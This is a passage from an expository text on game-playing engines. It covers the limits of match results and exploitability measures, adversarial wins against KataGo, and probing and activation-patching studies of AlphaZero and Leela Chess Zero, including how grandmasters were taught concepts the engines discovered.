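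Matches against strong opponents can miss most of an engine's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues measured this in Leduc poker, a version so small that a computer can find the exact best response. A program trained for 100,000 episodes lost 0.72 points a game to a nearly perfect opponent, about 30% of what it would have lost to the best response. Measured exactly, the trained program was slightly more exploitable than one that played at random. The nearly perfect opponent was designed only to be hard to exploit. Similarly, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, although anyone who spots the habit can win every round.

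Exploitability is too blunt a measure to compare Go engines. If an engine always plays the same way, a best response can win every game by repeating one winning line. A strong engine with one hidden flaw then has the same exploitability as an engine that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit, which is why the studies of KataGo report how much computation each attack used.

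A failed attack is weak evidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. In chess, the same method learned to beat an AlphaZero program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Other methods search for vulnerabilities directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which, without training an opponent, looks for situations where a program does badly.

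### Strength that runs in a circle

Playing strength is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The results for KataGo form a loop instead, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Stronger networks weren't always harder to beat. The early-passing adversary kept winning against the strongest KataGo network, playing without search, but won only about 22% of its games against an older, weaker one. That older network, also without search, lost every game to a program that placed legal stones at random. The patch against early passing ended those losses.

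These results seem to conflict with *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), which represents a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height shows how strong the strategies are, and width shows how many of them beat one another in loops. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the tip, so loops should become rarer as players improve.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of Go's skill range is enormously wide, with a loop of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in which each beats the next. In the proof, each player first fills one half of the board, and the order of its stones encodes which strategy it is using. Both then look up the winner in a shared table, and the other player resigns. People don't play this way, and the strategies are weak.

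The narrowing towards the tip is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested on about 1,000 programs per game. They built these from tree searches with different depths and random seeds, and used a 3 by 3 board for Go. None of the programs was trained to beat one particular opponent, so the test left out the kind of strategy that completes the loop around KataGo. The researchers did warn that training can produce very weak strategies that still beat a given opponent, and they mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

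In the simplest version of their model, strategies are grouped in layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Strategies that beat each other in a loop must then share a layer, because otherwise a lower strategy would beat a higher one. KataGo, top professionals and an adversary of novice strength would all be in the same layer, which makes the layers useless as a measure of skill.

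A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it concerns near-perfect play, and that KataGo, though far stronger than people, is still far from perfect. The evidence fits that reply. But ratings don't measure how far an engine is from perfect play, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a highly rated engine to be free of such loops.

### What a clean record proves

If an engine has never failed in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

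$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an engine wins all n of its test games, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against professionals, so a loss rate of up to about 15% remains plausible. Wang and colleagues give a slightly wider margin, with a win rate as low as 83.16%, because they use a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% on each side. To show that an engine loses fewer than one game in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 games without a loss.

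The bound applies only to trials that come from the same source as the sample. After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against early passing, it won all 1,000 games against the first adversary, which puts its loss rate against that adversary below about 0.3%. The ring adversary then won all 1,048 games against the same patched engine playing without search. The bound was correct, but it did not cover opponents that steered the game into other kinds of positions.

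KataGo's network from May 2023 had a similar history. Searching only 32 positions a move, it won all 50 games against the original ring adversary, so by the rule of three, its loss rate against that adversary was probably no more than about 6%. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even with the network searching 4,096 positions a move.

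## Which human concepts can be read from AlphaZero

Researchers can look for a particular concept inside an engine's network, whereas match results can't show whether the engine has learned it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched for about 200 human chess concepts in a network that had never seen a human game. They trained it for a million steps, updating its parameters on 4,096 positions at each step, and saved copies called checkpoints along the way. The researchers included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

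### How a probe works

The method has five steps:

1. Collect positions. The team took 100,000 games from an archive of human chess, removed duplicate positions, and drew up to 100,000 positions for training each probe. For most concepts they set aside another 30,000 for choosing the probe's settings and 30,000 for the final test.
2. Label each position. A concept here is any function that turns a position into a number. Stockfish 8, an older version of the conventional engine, has handwritten formulas for mobility, king safety, threats and an overall score. The team added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.
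3. Run each position through the network and record the activations. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers, each with 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in total.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the label from one layer's activations. This formula is the probe.
5. Score the probe on the test positions, which it has not seen.

The team repeated this for every concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, which shows when in training and how deep in the network a concept becomes readable.

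For position *n*, let **z**<sub>n</sub> be the layer's activations and *c*<sub>n</sub> the label. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant *b*. Fitting it means finding the weights **w** and the constant that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_i |w_i|+|b|\right)$$

The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of them to zero and so makes the probe "sparse". A sparse probe can combine only a few activations, which limits how much of the concept it can work out for itself. The score on the test positions is

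$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar{c})^2}$$

where *ĉ*<sub>m</sub> is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1.

For example, the material count that beginners learn gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A player with a queen, a rook and five pawns has 19 points, and an opponent with two rooks, a bishop and four pawns has 17, so the label is the difference, 2. If the labels for four test positions are 2, −1, 0 and 3, and the probe predicts 1.5, −1, 0.5 and 3, the squared errors add up to 0.5. The average label is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 10, so *r*² is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95.

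The penalty on a probe's weights matters even for a concept as simple as material. The network's input marks where every piece stands, so a probe could count material directly by giving each square the right weight for each type of piece. For one player, these weights add up to 1,328, which adds about 4 to the probe's loss at the smallest penalty tested (λ = 0.003). That is small if the player's total has a variance of, say, 100, because a probe that always answers with the average would have a loss of 100. For the difference between the players, the absolute values of the weights add up to 2,656, which adds about 8 to the loss. If the difference has a variance of only 4, always answering with the average gives a lower loss.

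This would explain what McGrath and colleagues found. Each player's total was easy to predict at every layer, including the input, and at every stage of training. The difference between the totals became predictable only after training, and was easier to predict in deeper layers. By then the network had presumably stored the difference in few enough activations for a sparse probe to use.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

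Stockfish's overall score, which combines all its other scores, was surprisingly easy to read from AlphaZero's network. From 64,000 training steps onward, *r*² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes also accurately detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent would have checkmate in one if it were their turn. Accuracy for the mate threat rose throughout the network. The network therefore computes something about the opponent's possible replies before any tree search begins.

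Other concepts were harder to read. Scores were low for several concepts about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Stockfish's overall measure of threats was harder to read than specific threats. In well-trained networks, accuracy for threats, the difference in piece count and the balance between types of pieces peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. Later layers may use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that can't be read with a linear formula.

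The largest errors also followed a pattern, which reflected a real difference between the engines. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search plays out the exchange before scoring. AlphaZero's search doesn't extend exchanges this way, so its network needs to take them into account.

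The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts. They compared the results with AlphaZero's opening moves and with Kramnik's assessment of games between checkpoints. He looked at 100 random games for each pair of checkpoints before seeing the other results.

| Training steps | Concepts | Opening moves | Kramnik's reading of the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the value output | Almost no preference | Crude grasp of material; loses pieces in exchanges |
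| 32,000 | Many concepts become easier to read; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the value output | Rapid shift to standard moves, from about 25,000 steps | Solid on material; underestimates attacks on its king |
| 64,000 | Stockfish's score readable with *r*² above 0.75 | Main choices settled by about 60,000 steps | Better at king safety |
| 128,000 | Stockfish's score levels off; piece values close to the textbook ones | Slow refinement | Judges well which attacks will succeed |

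AlphaZero's opening preferences changed especially fast during training. When White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 possible replies. The untrained network gave the four most popular replies 20% of the probability, as it would by chance, and within a few tens of thousands of training steps it gave them 80%.

The three kinds of evidence agree that AlphaZero learned about material first and king safety later. This is good evidence that the probes track something real about its development, although Kramnik's comments are one expert's impressions. The concept results were also nearly the same in a second training run, but opening choices were less stable. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a pawn move nearly as much. Networks can apparently learn similar concepts and still prefer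 different moves.

### What a high score doesn't prove

Every concept in the study is a function of the position, so the input already contains the information needed to compute it. The network's layers can't add information about the position, but they can lose it or rearrange it into a form that is easier to read. A probe's score therefore measures how easily a simple formula can read a concept, and the natural first control is to run the same probe on the input alone. If it does as well there, the layers haven't made the concept easier for the probe to read.

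The probe might also compute the concept itself rather than read it from AlphaZero's activations. A linear probe with 16,384 weights can usually fit any labels on that many positions, so only scores on unseen positions count. McGrath and colleagues added a control with random numbers as labels. This guards against overfitting, but it is a weak test of what the probe can compute on its own, since nothing can predict independent random numbers for new positions.

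Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made the random-label control more demanding for language models. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could memorise the labels and apply them to new text. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real concept} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

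*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the concept. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor copy of the real task, because the best way to solve the control task is to memorise the words. A probe that is bad at memorising could still be good at working out a structured concept.

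Another control is to probe an untrained network. Random layers turn the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which will help a probe by accident. In the chess study, the earliest checkpoints serve as this control, and probes for Stockfish's evaluation scored very low on them.

A low probe score doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept. Suppose a channel activates on the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. A sparse probe might give weight only to the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so score poorly even though the channel marks a capturable queen on any square.

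These controls don't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. The probe may also have found something that usually accompanies the concept in the sampled games, rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues say their method measures correlation, not causation. To find out whether a concept affects play, researchers have to test the engine's moves or alter its activations.

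### Testing for use in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on empty cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of their own stones. Stones never move and can't be captured. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other.

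In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play for nine such patterns, using an AlphaZero-style program trained on a 9 by 9 board. For each pattern they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered at random. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which preserved the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. Probes did much better on the unshuffled boards, especially when the pattern was already connected to the edges and could decide the game immediately.

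The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. On each board, the opponent threatened to win, and the program could prevent this only by playing the pattern correctly. By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns to win.

AlphaZero did less well with dead and captured cells, which neither player should fill because they can no longer affect the result. It still played such moves in 25% of the tests, and the probes also read these concepts less well. AlphaZero may lack the concepts, or it may be indifferent to wasted moves, because its training rewards winning but gives no bonus for winning quickly. In one won position, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A wasted move does no harm when the win is already certain, so these failures are weaker evidence of a missing concept than a lost game would be.

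During training, the program's moves began to improve before the probes did, and search passed the tests before the policy output did. Search seems to find a pattern before the network learns it. A concept can therefore show up in an engine's play before a probe can find it in the network.

All the helpful patterns were tested on boards where the opponent was about to complete a chain, so a general habit of blocking could explain part of the program's success. Lovering and colleagues reply that the program did better on some patterns than on others, which suggests that the pattern itself matters. They also didn't alter the activations that their probes read, so they can't tell whether a mistake in recognising a pattern causes a mistake in play.

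### Changing the activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) altered activations in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero to find out whether it considers future moves without any tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

The puzzle set started as 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move. Puzzles that a much smaller network could solve were removed, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. Puzzles that Leela got wrong were also removed, which left about 22,500.

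In one of them, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 while it is still choosing the first move. Activation patching tests this in four steps:

1. Run the original position and record the probability the network gives to the knight move.
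2. Make a small change on another square, here h6, so that the knight move no longer works. Run this "corrupted" position and save its activations.
3. Run the original position again, but at layer 10 replace the 768 numbers for h4 with the saved ones. The remaining layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the new probability of the knight move with the first one.

The researchers measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right first move. Across all the puzzles, swapping the numbers on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the corrupted square and the square of the first move, had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

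Such a swap is informative only if the corrupted position differs in the right way. The team again used the small, weak network, choosing changes that barely affected it but spoiled the winning move for Leela. This was meant to make the difference depend on something a simple judgement would miss.

They then traced how the information gets from the later square to the earlier one. Each attention step has 24 parallel units called heads, each with its own table of how much each square draws from every square. In one head in the twelfth layer, they set to zero only the entry that lets the first move's square draw on the third move's square. This lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and it had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together.

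A probe could also predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. There is much stronger evidence for look-ahead than for any of the concepts in the AlphaZero study, because changing the relevant activations changed the chosen move.

However, Jenner and colleagues tested only difficult puzzles that Leela solves, about 2.5% of the original set, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually because White had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

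*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines, counting each player's turn as one move. Leela's network clearly represented the fifth move in many types of puzzle. The seventh move was barely readable and seems close to the limit. Different attention heads mattered for different arrangements of squares, and some mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

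In about 600 other puzzles, Leela was undecided between two first moves. Patching the later square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which suggests that the network weighs both. A probe could also read the opponent's moves accurately, but patching their squares had little effect on the chosen move. The network may use this information in a diffuse way that patching one square at a time misses, or it may hardly use it. Cruz says the tests can't show whether the network is planning or matching very sophisticated patterns.

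### When the network finds the right move and drops it

A network can compute the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer of the same Leela network directly into its policy output, which shows the move it would choose if the later layers did nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, this gave the winning move at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

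Leela's look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move had an effect, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that Leela solves. Most of the winning lines (87%) involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. The last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

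On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. A preference for safety is probably useful in ordinary games and harmful in these positions. The researchers don't know exactly how the network implements this preference, and they tested the cause in only one network.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training data. On average, 93% of its visits went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. They conclude that such positions most likely never came up in training. The preference for safety would then be a shortcut, like KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Enough search finds the right move, as it does in some of the ring positions.

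For a concept to be robust, the network must recognise the property, and that recognition must determine its move. The forgotten puzzles separate these two requirements. A good probe score is evidence only that the network recognises the property.

### Which positions the studies sampled

Even for recognition, the evidence covers only positions like those in the samples. The AlphaZero study tested its probes on positions they hadn't seen, but these came from the same archive of human games as the training positions. Suppose a probe fails on a kind of position that makes up one in 20,000, as dying rings did in the earlier example. A test set of 30,000 would contain one or two of them. If the probe were wrong by five standard deviations on each, *r*² would fall by 25/20,000, or about 0.001, so a score of 0.75 would still round to 0.75.

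The other studies also had limits. The Hex boards included random stones, so they were more varied than boards from normal games, but the patterns came from a short list that people teach beginners. The look-ahead studies took their puzzles from human games and mostly kept the ones Leela solves. None of these researchers trained an opponent to find positions where a concept fails, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

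A similar study of KataGo could easily miss its trouble with rings. A probe that predicts from KataGo's activations whether a group will live might score very well because the test set would be full of ordinary groups. Testing the same probe only on rings would be more informative. If it failed, the layer's version of the concept would not extend to rings. If it succeeded, the problem would be in how later layers use the concept, as it was in the forgotten puzzles.

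## Where engine concepts and human concepts differ

The researchers who probed AlphaZero chose concepts in advance that people had already named, and tested for them on positions from human games. A network's representation of such a concept may become hard to detect in less familiar positions. The network may also use concepts that people have never had. Two studies of chess networks looked for these mismatches.

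### Human concepts in shuffled chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network with 270 million parameters. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, then trained the network to predict those 15 billion estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move separately and picks the best, without any search. Its Lichess rating in fast games was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against bots. It also finished well behind AlphaZero and Stockfish in a tournament between engines, so it is a very strong player but not clearly a superhuman one.

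Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed this network for six concepts from chess strategy. One was the knight outpost, a square deep in the opponent's territory where a pawn protects the knight and no enemy pawn can attack it. The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions for testing engines, with 100 for each of 15 themes (jomega, *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*). The six concepts therefore cover about 600 of them.

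The team then built a second set from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces are shuffled before the game starts. The pieces move as usual, but memorised openings become useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each concept.

The researchers trained three kinds of probe:

- A concept vector is a sparse set of weights that gives positions with the concept a higher score than positions without it.
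- Logistic regression estimates the probability that a position has the concept.
- A small neural network does the same, but it reads the activations for all 79 tokens (units of input, such as the contents of one square). The other two probes read only the activations at the token for the move.

The table shows the accuracy of the first two probes after training on standard positions. Guessing would score about 50%.

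| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.60% | 72.36% | 79.60% | 67.92% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68% | 74.59% | 81.83% | 72.57% |
| Advance of f, g or h pawns | 84.60% | 75.83% | 77.24% | 70.41% |
| Advance of a, b or c pawns | 83.29% | 76.53% | 76.99% | 72.50% |
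| Open files and diagonals | 78.33% | 71.25% | 72.86% | 63.33% |
| Centre control | 77.19% | 72.91% | 70.62% | 69.17% |

The neural probe's accuracy was 57–67% on standard positions and 52–59% on Chess960. It fell in all 18 comparisons, by 7.6 points on average, and by ten points or more in only four. Lomasov and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop as 10–20%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and has no abstract understanding of the concepts.

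### Is the network memorising?

The network can't be looking up whole positions, because it solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles Ruoss and colleagues tested it on, and only 1.33% of those puzzles started from a board in the training data. If memorisation explains the drop, it must be of a looser kind, such as relying on arrangements of pieces that are common in standard games.

The drop could also come from the probe, which may have learned to detect the usual arrangement of pieces around an outpost in standard games. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well there. Training new probes only on Chess960 should settle this, but those probes did no better. On knight outposts, the concept vector scored 72.49% and logistic regression scored 58.86%. These low scores are hard to interpret because the probes had only 40 training examples of each concept,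 with 1,024 activations per example.

A concept vector trained on both sets together scored 82.18% on a mixed test for knight outposts. If the test kept the proportions of the data, five sevenths of its positions were standard. If accuracy on those stayed at 83.60%, accuracy on the Chess960 positions must have been about 79%, which would recover more than half of the loss. But the same calculation for centre control gives an implausible 97%, so the numbers are too noisy to give more than a hint that training on both sets helps.

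With 40 positive and 40 negative examples, chance alone can move an accuracy of 72% by about ten points in either direction, so any single drop in the table could be mostly luck. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, which is probably not luck, although the comparisons share a network and many positions.

The labels are also an imperfect guide to which boards contain a concept. Swaminathan and Corbit (2009) named the outpost theme in *STS (v3.0)* "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning", which covers many knight moves that have nothing to do with outposts. Swaminathan (2010) describes the centre control theme as posting a piece in the centre, with no pawn moves. The themes describe the move a player should make, so a board from another theme may also contain an outpost.

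Two of the probes read the network's activations at the token for its chosen move. To recognise the theme "advance of a, b or c pawns", such a probe might only need to detect that the move starts on one of those three files. It could do this from an early layer, before the network has computed much about the position. A probe trained on the move alone would show how much of the score comes from the move itself, but Lomasov and colleagues don't report one.

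Testing how a network plays avoids most of these problems. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to choose Stockfish's preferred move. It was a much weaker player, at about the middle of the Lichess rankings. Against a deliberately weakened Stockfish, it ranked between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess and between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. On Lichess, however, its ratings were nearly the same, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960.

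Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays standard chess and Chess960 by the same kind of search, while people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. The network depended on familiar positions, but so did its opponents on Lichess, most of whom were probably people with sound concepts of outposts and open files. Doing worse in Chess960 is therefore weak evidence that a player has no abstract concepts. Lomasov and colleagues write that the stronger network also falls to near amateur level in Chess960. This much larger drop is better evidence of dependence on familiar positions than the probe scores are.

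### Why the scores fall in later layers

Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Logistic regression scored 70–85% in the early layers and 50–65% by layer 15, near the end of the network. They interpret this as a shift from human-like representations to "alien" ones.

A simpler explanation is that the network outputs only a prediction of the win percentage after one move, so in the late layers the activations at the move token need to carry little besides that prediction. An outpost may have raised the prediction by a few points several layers earlier, after which the outpost no longer needs to be readable from the activations. This may also be why the threat scores that McGrath and colleagues measured in AlphaZero peaked at an early layer.

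Results from other networks are also evidence against a general drift away from human concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports concept vectors for knight outposts in AlphaZero's last layers that scored between 0.9 and 1. The test compared good and bad lines of play, so the vectors may partly detect good moves in general. In Leela's network, Sandmann and colleagues found that the preference for most of Stockfish's concepts rises or falls steadily from layer 11 to the output. Leela's late layers seem to weigh human concepts against one another to choose a move.

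Relying on deeper layers doesn't by itself show that a network uses nonhuman concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level. At higher skill settings, the network relied on deeper layers, although it was still imitating people.

### How researchers extract new concepts from AlphaZero

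Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. Their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. In practice, this means something that one player can teach another and that helps the learner solve new positions. They represent each concept as a vector of weights on the activations in one of AlphaZero's layers.

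To find a vector, they use the tree search. In a given position, the search settles on a best line of play and rejects others. Whatever idea motivates the chosen line should be more strongly present along it than along a rejected one. Let **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> the activations after *t* moves of a rejected line, and *T* the length of the lines. The method looks for the sparsest vector **v** that fits:

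$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ \ge\ \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

For example, suppose a layer has three activations, which are (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4) along the chosen line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 4) along the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the rejected line, so it meets both conditions with one non-zero weight. A vector of zeros also satisfies the formula as written, so a useful solution needs some margin between the two lines.

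For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off after one or more moves, so the vector has to meet more conditions and is less likely to fit by accident.

To improve their chances of finding new ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They searched two late layers, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The difference may reflect knowledge that human players lack, but activations can vary for many reasons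 unrelated to knowledge.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The method produces many vectors, including some that describe familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues apply two filters.

To test whether a concept is teachable, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* trains an earlier, weaker checkpoint of AlphaZero on positions where the concept underlies AlphaZero's plan. Before training, this student agrees with AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions. After the student is trained, the paper measures its agreement with AlphaZero on other positions for the same concept and compares it with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

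After 50 passes through a small set of concept positions, students matched checkpoints that had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But these students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The concept positions may be better training material in general, so faster learning doesn't prove that each vector isolates a single idea.

The researchers test whether a concept is novel by rebuilding its vector twice, first from the main directions in which activations vary in human games and then from those in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the squared error of the human reconstruction minus that of the AlphaZero reconstruction. Suppose a concept's vector is (0, 0.6, 0.8). If human games vary only in the first two directions, the best human reconstruction is (0, 0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's games vary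 in all three directions, its error is 0 and the score is 0.64. A concept passes if its score is positive however many directions the researchers use. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the previous one, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty score compares games, which reflect only part of what people know. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky or hard to carry out, and the plan would still count as novel.

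### Teaching four grandmasters

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles from three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

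| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |

The study lists the fourth gain as 6 percentage points, which would be correct for a score of 7 of 16. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 50. Without the first grandmaster, the rise is from 33% to 49%, which chance would produce about one time in seven.

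Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The average gain is still more than two standard errors above zero if the error is close to that minimum, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

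The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had run that comparison for their student networks. Some of the grandmasters' gain may come from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but think players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They present the result as a proof of concept.

### What the grandmasters found unnatural

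In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreated to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of 3 points on the count that beginners learn. It got no immediate attack in return and continued to develop its pieces. White is better in the resulting position, but would be lost in the same position with that pawn still on its original square. The detour to g5 therefore makes sense only to a player who already foresees the queen sacrifice.

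In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. The grandmaster called the first move useful but the pawn push "not natural". Others described the positions as "very complicated", and one said after seeing AlphaZero's solution that the idea was hard to spot.

Schut and colleagues also report objections about practical play in the 2023 version of the study. They point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas a person tries to beat a human opponent who may be tired or short of time. A grandmaster can therefore agree that AlphaZero's move is best and still have good reason to play another.

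*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy enters human culture only if people can recognise that it is better, learn it and pass it on. The grandmaster study tested learning over a short period, but not whether the players kept the ideas or taught them to anyone. Go offers broader evidence that people can adopt a machine's ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes 2023 research that found human players improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategy.

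### Human summaries and facts that the rules settle

Both studies call something a human concept when people have a name for it or use it in their games. But the names cover two very different kinds of concept, and it matters much more when an engine departs from one kind than from the other.

The advice that a knight on an outpost is strong summarises the experience of many games, and it has exceptions. People can check exactly whether a square is an outpost, but a player gains nothing under the rules for putting a knight there. A perfect player could win every winnable game without using the advice. The same is true of advice about piece values, control of the centre and keeping pawns in front of the king.

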